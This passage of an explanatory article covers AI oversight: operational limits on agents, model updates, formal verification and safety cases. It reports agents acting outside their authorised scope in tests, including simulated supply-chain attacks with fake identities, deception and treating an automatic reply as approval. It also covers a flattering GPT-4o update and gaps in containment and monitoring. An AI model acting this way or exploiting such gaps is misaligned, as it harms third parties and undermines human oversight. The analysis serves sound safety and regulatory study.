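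The shuttle stops automatically when its sensor detects too much rain. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 27 June, but a person then had to decide whether to stop, and nobody did. A stricter envelope would have ended the run as soon as an agent reached a forbidden system and required somebody senior to restart it.

Other organisations had trouble with their boundaries too. Anthropic traced four incidents to evaluations in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents live internet access so they could download tools for a simulated break-in. According to OpenAI, AISI's prompt named the networks they could attack and several systems that were out of scope. Some agents still took what AISI calls sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and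 organisations. A list of forbidden systems can't cover the rest of the internet, so it would have been safer to use software that restricted the agents to a list of permitted systems.

### How often do agents leave their scope?

AISI later measured such behaviour in simulations. It tested whether a model would carry out a supply-chain attack by planting harmful code in software that others use, even though that software was outside its assigned task. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2%. Astra created fake identities, deceived simulated developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

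AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block harmful cyber activity. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that AISI also gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts. This may have made the model more likely to try an unusual route. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. The main uncertainty is whether the model recognised the simulation and behaved differently because of it.

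In many runs, Astra asked for permission first. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that a person probably hadn't written the reply. The refund agent can't make this mistake, because its program waits for an employee's decision and the model doesn't interpret the answer.

Other tests rank the same two models differently.

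| Test | What it counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Attempts to cheat through out-of-scope or prohibited actions in cyber tests | 12.6% | Not included |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| AISI, September 2026 | Completed supply-chain attacks in simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The July figure comes from Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), and OpenAI's figures come from Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI cites its own tests as evidence that Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope. This can be true of ordinary tasks even if Astra does worse in AISI's simulations. Completing an attack also takes skill, so Sol's lower rate in those simulations may partly reflect failed attempts. A regulator setting a limit on out-of-scope behaviour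 would need to count attempts as well as successes, and specify the test's instructions and safeguards.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Punto Informatico links the decision to concern that existing protections might not be enough for future models.

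OpenAI could have released the model with tighter limits around it. Its decision suggests that it did not trust such limits to make up for the model's behaviour, at least for a product that many customers would connect to their own tools. It continued with a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI has since tested.

### Are limits outside the model enough?

Some engineers would prefer to enforce an agent's limits with software outside the model, as with the drone, rather than depend at all on the model's intentions. The agent would then stay within its limits even if the model had a hidden trigger or pursued a proxy objective.

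This argument depends on the enforcing software being correct. Suppose the airline's programmers forgot to reject negative amounts. A request to refund −€500 would lower both B and D, and the agent could then pay €700 on the same booking without approval. A capable agent that can run code may search for such errors, whereas a drone's network doesn't search its monitor for them.

A recent test shows how capable AI agents are at breaking into networks. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in, and expected it to withstand every model released in 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened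 cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

The network had no security staff, and AISI had turned off one Windows protection for technical reasons. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The result therefore doesn't show that these models can break out of any well-defended system. But configuration errors also played a part in Anthropic's incidents, so a realistic assessment of a barrier has to allow for them. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

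The refund agent is much easier to contain than these examples suggest. It can't run code and acts only through four narrow tools, so programmers have little software to get right. Limits outside the model can probably prevent its worst failures. Those limits are much less dependable for an agent that writes and runs its own programs, because it can look for flaws in whatever contains it. Evidence about how the model behaves also matters for such an agent. OpenAI's plan after the Hugging Face incident reflects this by covering monitoring and model training as well as containment.

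### What do tight limits cost?

The opposite objection is that an agent confined this tightly is hardly worth having. OpenAI says in its report that its controls "balanced security and utility" because some tasks needed browsing or software packages. An agent that must ask for approval before every action also leaves its supervisor much of the work.

For refunds, the amount of staff time needed depends on where the airline sets the limits. Suppose it receives 300 requests a day and an employee needs five minutes to check one. Checking all of them would take 25 hours, but checking only the 20 largest would take less than two.

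The daily limit is more of a problem. After a storm, thousands of passengers might claim refunds at once, and the agent would stop after paying 50 refunds of €100, when the airline needed it most. The airline could exempt refunds for flights that its own records show as cancelled, because the program can check that without relying on the model. Limits tied to facts that ordinary software can verify restrict the agent's useful work less than a single cap on everything.

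A programming agent has fewer such facts to rely on. It may take hundreds of actions in one task, and a person who had to approve each one would soon approve them without reading them. Its operator can still give it a copy of the code to work on and require approval only before the changes reach customers. This keeps most of the benefit when the work is reversible, but helps much less with an agent whose job is to contact people, buy things or administer live systems.

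Operators can also widen permissions gradually. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation, because the most worrying behaviour of one Anthropic model appeared only once staff were using it. The airline might start with a €50 refund limit and raise it after staff had checked 300 refunds without finding an error. By the rule of three, that would put the error rate for small refunds below about 1%, but larger claims may differ, so staff would have to keep checking.

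Even a well-chosen envelope for each agent can fail to cover how agents interact. In a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, Nugteren describes a stock market crash in which trading algorithms briefly wiped out nearly $1 trillion within minutes, although no single system had malfunctioned. If passengers send their own agents to claim refunds, and those agents learn from each other which wording works, every agent could stay within its permissions and the airline could still reach its daily refund limit by nine in the morning.

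## What happens when an approved system changes?

A test or an operational envelope applies to one version of a system, but developers keep retraining their systems, repairing faults and adding features. Requiring a new approval for every change would delay repairs, but if no change needed approval, regulators would soon be relying on tests of a version that nobody uses any more.

### Why a small update can have distant effects

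In ordinary code, a reviewer can often work out whom an edit will affect. The hand-written lending rule from the first section refuses anyone who wants to borrow more than four times their income. If a programmer changes "four" to "five", the outcome can change only for people who want to borrow between four and five times their income.

Training doesn't work this way, because every case shares the same parameters. Suppose the lender gives its old formula one more example, a newcomer who earns €40,000, has a misread 0 for months since the last missed payment, and repaid in full. The formula had given this person p = 0.50. One training step changes the parameters by

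Δa = η(y − p), Δb = η(y − p)·I, Δc = η(y − p)·M

where y is 1 because the newcomer repaid, and η is a small step size that the developer chooses. The score of another applicant, with income I′ and M′ months since a missed payment, then changes by

Δz = η(y − p)·(1 + I·I′ + M·M′)

With η = 0.0001, the newcomer's score rises by 0.08, which lifts their probability to 0.52. They are still refused, because the threshold is 0.80. But the score of an established customer who earns €60,000 and missed a payment eight months ago rises by 0.12, which lifts their probability from 0.79 to 0.81. The lender's attempt to help newcomers has therefore changed this customer's decision from refusal to approval.

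An auditor can calculate such side effects for a formula with three parameters. In a neural network, they depend on how much two cases rely on the same parameters, and nobody can tell that by inspecting the network. So the developer has to run the old and new versions on many cases and compare the results, and will miss any side effect that doesn't appear in those cases.

### The flattering GPT-4o

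On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

The update combined several changes, including new ways to use customer feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

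A made-up example shows how a modest change in rewards can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main reward and 0.5 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If user feedback has weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the totals are

honest: 0.9 − 0.4w

flattering: 0.7 + 0.2w

The two are equal when w is one third, so a developer who raised w from 0.30 to 0.36 would reverse which answer the training favours.

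The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the training, so a model that had learned to please raters was likely to do well.

None of the pre-release tests specifically measured flattery, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of its good results with users, and later called this the wrong decision.

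By Sunday 27 April, feedback and early usage had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each chat, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. This was safer than hurriedly retraining the model because the company already knew how the old version behaved.

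OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It has since promised to test for flattery and to let behavioural problems block a release even when the measured results are good.

### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, can review some changes to a device before the manufacturer makes them. The manufacturer describes the changes in a predetermined change control plan and submits it with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make those changes without a new application, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) explains. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

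*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* lists the three parts of a plan: the description of modifications, the modification protocol and the impact assessment. Suppose a manufacturer sells a network that detects pneumonia in X-rays from two makers' scanners, and wants to add scanners from a third maker, C.

| Part of the plan | What it covers | What the manufacturer might write |
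|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes | Retrain the same network with images from maker C. Its medical use stays the same. |
| Modification protocol | Data, retraining, tests and release, with pass marks set in advance | Collect 3,000 images from five hospitals. Detect at least 85% of pneumonia cases on C's scanners, and lose no more than 5 percentage points on the old ones. |
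| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of the changes | More hospitals can use the network, but retraining may make it worse on the old scanners. |

After retraining, the manufacturer tests both versions on 400 pneumonia cases from the old scanners. The old version detects 360 and the new one 356. The new version misses b = 14 cases that the old one caught, and catches c = 10 that the old one missed. The difference in detection rate, its standard error and the lower end of its 95% confidence interval are

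d = (c − b)/n = −4/400 = −0.01

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n ≈ 0.012

d − 1.96·SE ≈ −0.034

The loss is probably no more than 3.4 points, so the new version passes. But suppose 50 of the 400 patients were too ill to stand and had their X-rays taken in bed. The old version caught 45 of these cases and the new one only 37. The detection rate for the sickest patients has dropped by 16 points, but small gains among the other patients mask the drop in the overall rate.

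A separate pass mark for bedside images would reveal the loss, but it would require more cases. With only 50, a new version that missed one case the old version detected, but detected one the old version missed, would have the same detection rate. It would still fail, because the lower confidence limit on the difference would be −5.5 points.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a real update that had to pass checks of this kind, the retraining of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original on a locked test set that shared no patients with the training data. It also had to perform no worse than the old version within subgroups.

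A change plan would have required OpenAI to test the combined update, which it did anyway. The plan would have caught the flattery only if someone had thought to include a pass mark for it.

### How common are these plans?

The FDA authorised 168 AI devices in 2024, and 28 of them (16.7%) had a change control plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. The FDA's full list had 1,247 AI devices by December 2025, according to *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026). Many of those are older, so the share with a plan may well be lower for the full list.

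The FDA has not yet decided how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that the agency had authorised none by April 2026. On 18 August it published a discussion paper on these devices and invited comments until 19 October. The discussion paper is neither draft guidance nor policy, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). AI is also among the FDA's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

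One suggestion in the discussion paper is to run a modified device through the benchmarks again. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) adds that if a language model graded the candidates and picked the update, the manufacturer should document an independent clinical evaluation, because a medical model can learn to give answers that the grading model scores highly, much as GPT-4o learned to give answers that pleased its users. The evidence for this in medicine is still recent, and much of it has not been peer reviewed.

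### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". This means a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), a system that keeps learning after release needs no new assessment for changes that its provider fixed in advance and described in the technical file.

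*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) compares this approach with the FDA's plans. The two look similar, but the FDA reviews a plan before the manufacturer can use it. The lender carries out its own conformity assessment, so it would both write and approve its plan.

The lender might write that it will retrain the network every three months and release any version with an AUC above 0.80. A new version could meet this condition and still reject a group that the old one treated fairly. Article 43(4) refers to planned changes to both the system and its performance, so an authority could argue that this plan is too vague.

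The transitional rules also give companies a reason not to improve old systems. If a bank redesigned an older, exempt credit model to treat newcomers fairly, the model could lose its exemption.

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as it is in use. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The usual deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died.

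If a retrained credit network began to reject newcomers, the refusals might breach discrimination law and so count as a serious incident. The reporting deadline depends on when the lender becomes aware of the incident, but wrongful refusals don't show up in its loan losses. To detect them, the lender's monitoring plan would have to compare approval rates for different groups before and after each update.

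### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, shows how such monitoring can work. American vehicle makers certify their own products, so no federal regulator had to approve the software that Waymo released on 20 August 2025. The release changed how the software predicts the movements of other road users.

An older feature made Waymo's cars move out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new predictions sometimes led the software to classify a car as blocking a school bus it had stopped for. The car then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the August release.

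| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
| 22 September | First known event, which Waymo finds through its own monitoring |
| 17 October | NHTSA, the road safety regulator, opens an evaluation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue an urgent fix |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix in all affected vehicles |
| 24 November | NHTSA asks Waymo about a fix and a recall |
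| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes a school bus in Austin as children board |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

Waymo had already changed the software by the time of the recall. The last installation came eight weeks after the first known event, and Waymo reported no collisions and 12 related traffic citations. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency's evaluation began instead with a media report about a Waymo car that drove around a school bus in Atlanta.

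Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles by July 2025, but they drove those miles on software without this fault. When an update changes how a car behaves, the miles driven before it become weaker evidence of its safety. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so the new fault was found quickly. That is a strong argument for monitoring, but the fault still had to occur on public roads, near children, before it was found.

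### Did the fix work?

The first doubts came from Austin. In the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), who heads NHTSA's defects office, cited 19 incidents that the city's school district had documented. The district complained that five of them happened after Waymo's 5 November letter about software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November, so some of the cars involved may not have had it yet.

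In the 12 January incident, the car stopped and asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators at the NTSB. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past, as did five other vehicles. Repairing the rule about blocking buses would not have prevented this mistake, so the fix may have removed only one of the causes.

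In November 2026, NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Violations therefore continued, but they may have been less frequent than before. The August release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, while NHTSA's evaluation continued for almost a year afterwards. Most incidents could fall in that longer period even if the fix had sharply reduced the rate.

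To work out the rate, NHTSA needs to know how often the cars meet school buses. It asked for that figure in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), along with the date, reason and software version for every relevant change since March 2020. The public can't do the calculation, because NHTSA keeps the incident totals confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

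Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but violations are cited only when someone catches them, and schools close for the summer. The new query does not establish that the fix failed.

Limiting where and when self-driving cars operate can protect children while engineers look for the causes of a fault. The Austin school district wanted Waymo to stop driving near schools when children arrive and leave until it could ensure that its cars would obey the law, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). When Waymo announced the recall, it promised to keep analysing its cars' performance and making necessary fixes.

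The company restricted its cars' operation in two later recalls. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the interim limits it set after finding that its cars might not stop for flooded lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers cars that entered construction zones at speed, and the company restricted motorway driving while it dealt with the problem. Such limits reduce the company's business, but they protect against causes that its engineers haven't found yet. The UN driving rules also require monitoring after release, and authorities that apply them will have to decide when a software fix alone is enough.

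### When the supplier changes the model

Waymo controlled its own software, but if the lender builds its credit system on another company's language model, the supplier can change that model without the lender doing anything.

The AI Act's definition of a substantial modification depends on the change and its effects, not on who made it. The lender might therefore need a new conformity assessment because of an update that it didn't request and may not know about. The Act requires the supplier to keep its documents for customers like the lender up to date. Article 25 also requires a written agreement on the information and technical access that the lender needs. Neither rule sets a minimum notice period for updates.

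A bank that bought the finished credit system would be in an even weaker position. As a deployer, it must monitor the system and report problems to the lender, but it may have no contract with the model's developer.

The FDA's discussion paper raises the same issue for medical devices, where a manufacturer may need to monitor the underlying model as well as its own. A change control plan doesn't fit this case well, because the manufacturer has to describe its modifications in advance and can't know what its supplier will change. The manufacturer could still commit to a fixed set of tests that every new version must pass before it reaches patients.

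This works only if the supplier keeps the old version available in the meantime. The lender could ask for that in its contract, along with advance notice of updates and enough time to test them. If the new version has failed when the supplier withdraws the old one, the lender needs another model or enough staff to process applications.

Without a fixed version, the lender can keep 500 old applications as a reference set and run them every night. If the model normally gives the same answers each time, and an update changes 1% of decisions at random, the chance of seeing at least one difference is

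1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99%

Many language models give different outputs from run to run, which makes the check less sensitive. If 2% of decisions differ each night without any update, the lender should expect about ten differences, and anything from four to 16 would be normal. An update that changed another 1% of decisions would add only about five. To detect a change that small, the lender would have to repeat the runs or compare the probabilities behind the decisions. The reference set would also have to include newcomers for the lender to notice that an update had affected them.

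Staying on an old version for as long as possible is also unsafe, because updates repair faults. A lender that froze the model to avoid a new assessment could be keeping a security flaw that the supplier has already fixed in newer versions.

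## Could regulators demand proof instead of test results?

The lender's 500 reference applications can reveal a harmful update only if it affects at least one of them. Formal verification covers every input in a defined set, including inputs that nobody thought to test.

To verify a neural network f, engineers choose a set of inputs X and a set of unsafe outputs S. A program called a solver then tries to prove that

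f(x) is not in S, for every x in X

If the claim is false, the solver may find a counterexample, an input in X with an unsafe output. It may instead run out of time and leave the question open.

### A proof with two neurons

Suppose a tiny network helps to steer the town's driverless shuttle. Its input x is the shuttle's distance from the left edge of a lane three metres wide, and its output y is the size of the steering correction in degrees:

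h₁ = max(0, 1 − x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 2)

y = h₁ + h₂

The first neuron is active near the left edge and the second near the right edge. The operator wants to prove that the correction never exceeds 1.5 degrees.

A quick method is to find the range of each neuron separately. Both stay between 0 and 1, so y can't exceed 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because it allows both neurons to reach their maximum together, which would require the shuttle to be at both edges of the lane at once.

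The exact method goes through every combination of active and inactive neurons.

| First neuron | Second neuron | Positions | Correction | Largest correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | 0 to 1 m | 1 − x | 1 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 1 to 2 m | 0 | 0 |
| Inactive | Active | 2 to 3 m | x − 2 | 1 |
| Active | Active | None | – | – |

The correction never exceeds 1 degree, so the claim holds for every position in the lane. If the operator had claimed a maximum of 0.8 degrees, the solver would have returned x = 0 as a counterexample.

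In each row, the network reduces to a simple linear formula, which standard software handles easily. The difficulty is that the number of rows grows exponentially with the number of neurons, as *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains. A network with 300 such neurons needs up to 2^300 rows, or about 10^90. Modern solvers therefore start with the quick method and split the problem into cases only where the result is too loose.

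*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt one exists. Solvers for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete, meaning they are designed never to accept a false claim but may fail to prove a true one.

### From aircraft advice to image recognition

Guy Katz and colleagues made the method practical for small networks with a solver they described in *Reluplex* (2017). They tried it on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, which tells aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network had 300 neurons and five inputs, about ten times the size that earlier methods could handle. One property they checked was that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise that there is no conflict. Some checks took seconds,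 others took days, and some did not finish.

Solvers compete every year on sets of such questions, and the organisers allow 116 seconds for each question about the aircraft networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The teams vote on which questions go in that track, so a regulator couldn't expect the same success rate on an unfamiliar network.

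| Network in the 2026 competition | Parameters | What the solver tries to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier for chatbots | 4,000 | Reworded sentences stay in the same class |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice is safe across whole ranges of positions and speeds |
| Two small image transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if pixels change by up to 1/255 of their range |
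| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same if someone alters certain pixels, sometimes only one |

The largest network has about 10,000 times as many parameters as the aircraft networks, but the questions about it are much narrower. The transformers use the same basic design as large language models, which have billions of parameters, but their developers made them unusually shallow and narrow so that solvers could handle them.

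The sentence classifier comes closest to a chatbot. One version recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. But a separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers only what the small classifier does with them. If a rewording produces numbers outside the range the engineers chose, the proof doesn't apply.

Developers can train networks to make proofs easier, but this usually lowers their accuracy. One network classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and a solver proved for 66.0% that the answer would stay correct if every pixel changed by up to 2/255. A network trained to withstand changes of 8/255 classified 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%. A wider version of the first network was slightly more accurate (85.4%), but the solver found proofs for fewer images (60.3%) and ran out of time more than twice as often. A regulator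 who demanded proofs could therefore push developers towards less accurate networks.

Solvers also make mistakes. One tool in the competition gave 955 wrong or invalid answers, largely because of a late bug, and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. Researchers are working on solvers that write out their proofs so that a second program can check them. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a result very close to the limit may not hold on the machine that runs the network.

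### What could the lender prove?

A proof could be useful for the lender's 300-input network. The lender might try to prove that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score, or that changing only the applicant's age never changes the decision. Both claims compare two runs of the same network, and a format the competition introduced this year lets engineers state them directly. An auditor who tests pairs of applications can check only some of the combinations that such a proof would cover.

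Neither proof would have protected the newcomers. The lender might even have proved that everyone with 60 months of clean payments and an income above €40,000 gets a loan. The network could satisfy this rule while the database gave it a 0 for every newcomer, because a proof covers how the network responds to the numbers it receives, not whether those numbers are true.

Proof is probably more useful for the ordinary software around a model. The airline's programmers could use a solver to prove that no sequence of requests makes their program pay more than €200 on one booking without approval. If the program still had the loophole for negative refunds, the solver could find it. The same approach suits the simple monitor and backup controller in run-time assurance.

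### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending guarantees of this kind to much more capable systems, using three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are unacceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

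Suppose an AI system controls the switches in a regional power grid. The world model would contain equations that predict how much current each line carries after a switch changes. The specification would set a maximum current for each line, and the verifier would check every proposed action before it took effect.

The guarantee depends heavily on the world model. If the verifier shows that the probability of an overload is at most ε according to the model, and engineers think there is a probability δ that the model is wrong in some way that matters, the most they can claim is

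P(overload) ≤ ε + δ

With ε at one in a billion and δ at 1%, the result is about 1%. A better proof would hardly change it, so the engineers would have to improve the model instead.

The main objection to the proposal is that nobody has an adequate model of the world in which a general-purpose assistant acts. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model only has to cover the effects that matter for the specification, in as much detail as the use requires, and should err on the side of caution where feasible. This reply is convincing for a power grid, where engineers already have good equations, but much less so for a chatbot, whose effects depend on what millions of people do with its answers.

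Writing a complete specification is also hard. No formula captures "treat applicants fairly" the way a number captures the maximum current in a power line. The proposal allows a set of specifications, or a probability distribution over several, so developers don't have to agree on a single wording. That helps when people disagree about a known harm, but not when every version omits a harm.

The objection about scale is that solvers can't handle networks with billions of parameters. The proposal partly avoids this problem by accepting a limit on probability instead of a strict proof. Engineers can also verify each action a network proposes rather than the network itself, as in the power grid example. But this works only if the verifier can predict the consequences of an action before the system has to take it.

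### What the funding has produced

ARIA, a British government research agency, funded the idea through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check other AI agents, and to achieve quantitative safety guarantees like those ARIA associates with nuclear power and passenger aviation.

The plan has changed considerably. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency intended to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation for the machine-learning work, and paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals. It then cancelled the selection. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), the programme's leaders explained that they now expected many of the planned capabilities to arrive soon anyway.

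ARIA says the programme has since moved its applied work towards cybersecurity. It now plans to build an open-source toolkit that lets groups of AI agents produce formally verified software and other products. This work is useful, but it is far from a numerical guarantee for a frontier model.

The 2026 solver competition partly supports the expectation that AI would take over much of the work. The second-place tool, Vibecheck, was largely the work of Anthropic's Claude, which wrote its code over two months under the direction of two researchers. If verified software becomes cheap to produce, regulators could reasonably demand proofs for payment limits, access controls and other barriers around a model, even though they can't get a proof for the model itself.

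### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case requires less than proof but more than a list of test results. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents a safety case as a way for developers to explain why a particular deployment is safe enough. The developer states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims that together imply it, and provides evidence for each. A reviewer then looks for gaps. The UN driving rules already require a safety case for automated vehicles.

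Suppose the airline claims that its refund agent can't pay out more than €5,000 a day without an employee's approval.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Gap a reviewer might look for |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can pay only through the refund program. | A list of its accounts, and attempts by security testers to find another route | Could the agent find an employee's password in an uploaded file? |
| The program never exceeds the limit. | A formal proof | Does the proof cover two requests that arrive at the same moment? |
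| All copies of the agent share one limit. | A test with 20 copies running | What happens if the copies lose contact with the shared database? |
| The airline uses the version that it checked. | Signed release records | Who can change the program in an emergency? |

If all four smaller claims are true, the main claim follows. But a reviewer who sees a 5% chance of error in each has to accept up to a 20% chance that at least one is false.

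The case is feasible because the claim is narrow. The claim doesn't cover whether the agent refuses valid refunds, and the airline would struggle to build a similar case that its agent treats every customer correctly.

### OpenAI's position

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company says that such documents should ideally amount to safety cases, which it calls an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

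The documents would cover the training, the containment of the model and live monitoring. A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the review process. Another member of the team looks for gaps and writes a dissenting report with a separate assessment of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, each of whom can veto the run.

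Some of the rules address failures in the Hugging Face incident. A training run now pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. In June, by contrast, staff saw an alert and let the run continue. If someone discovers a flaw that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI is supposed to activate a plan to pause every affected run.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and not the later use of a model inside or outside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said in November that the company had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage, from research to public release.

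### Who looks for the gaps?

A developer that wants to train a model has a reason to find its own argument convincing. OpenAI's dissenting report is a sensible safeguard, similar to the "effective challenge" that American bank supervisors expect, but everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, isn't sure the guidelines would be enough, though he thinks full implementation would put OpenAI "miles ahead of where we are today".

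Safety cases have gone wrong in other industries. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise, weakened by a general assumption that an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) draw on the experience of safety-critical industries to rethink the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI.

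OpenAI has brought in some outsiders. It signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, has six people working inside the company for four months to test four claims about subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developers:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
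- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Their reasoning would reveal it.

A reviewer could challenge the second claim if the models recognise the tests. The third claim depends on whether OpenAI's monitoring would have noticed an attempt. A reviewer could also challenge the fourth claim, because GPT-6 Astra often writes little or no reasoning.

Apollo will publish its conclusions, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence. Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. A regulator that relied on safety cases would need its own reviewers with enough access to check the evidence and enough power to stop a run.

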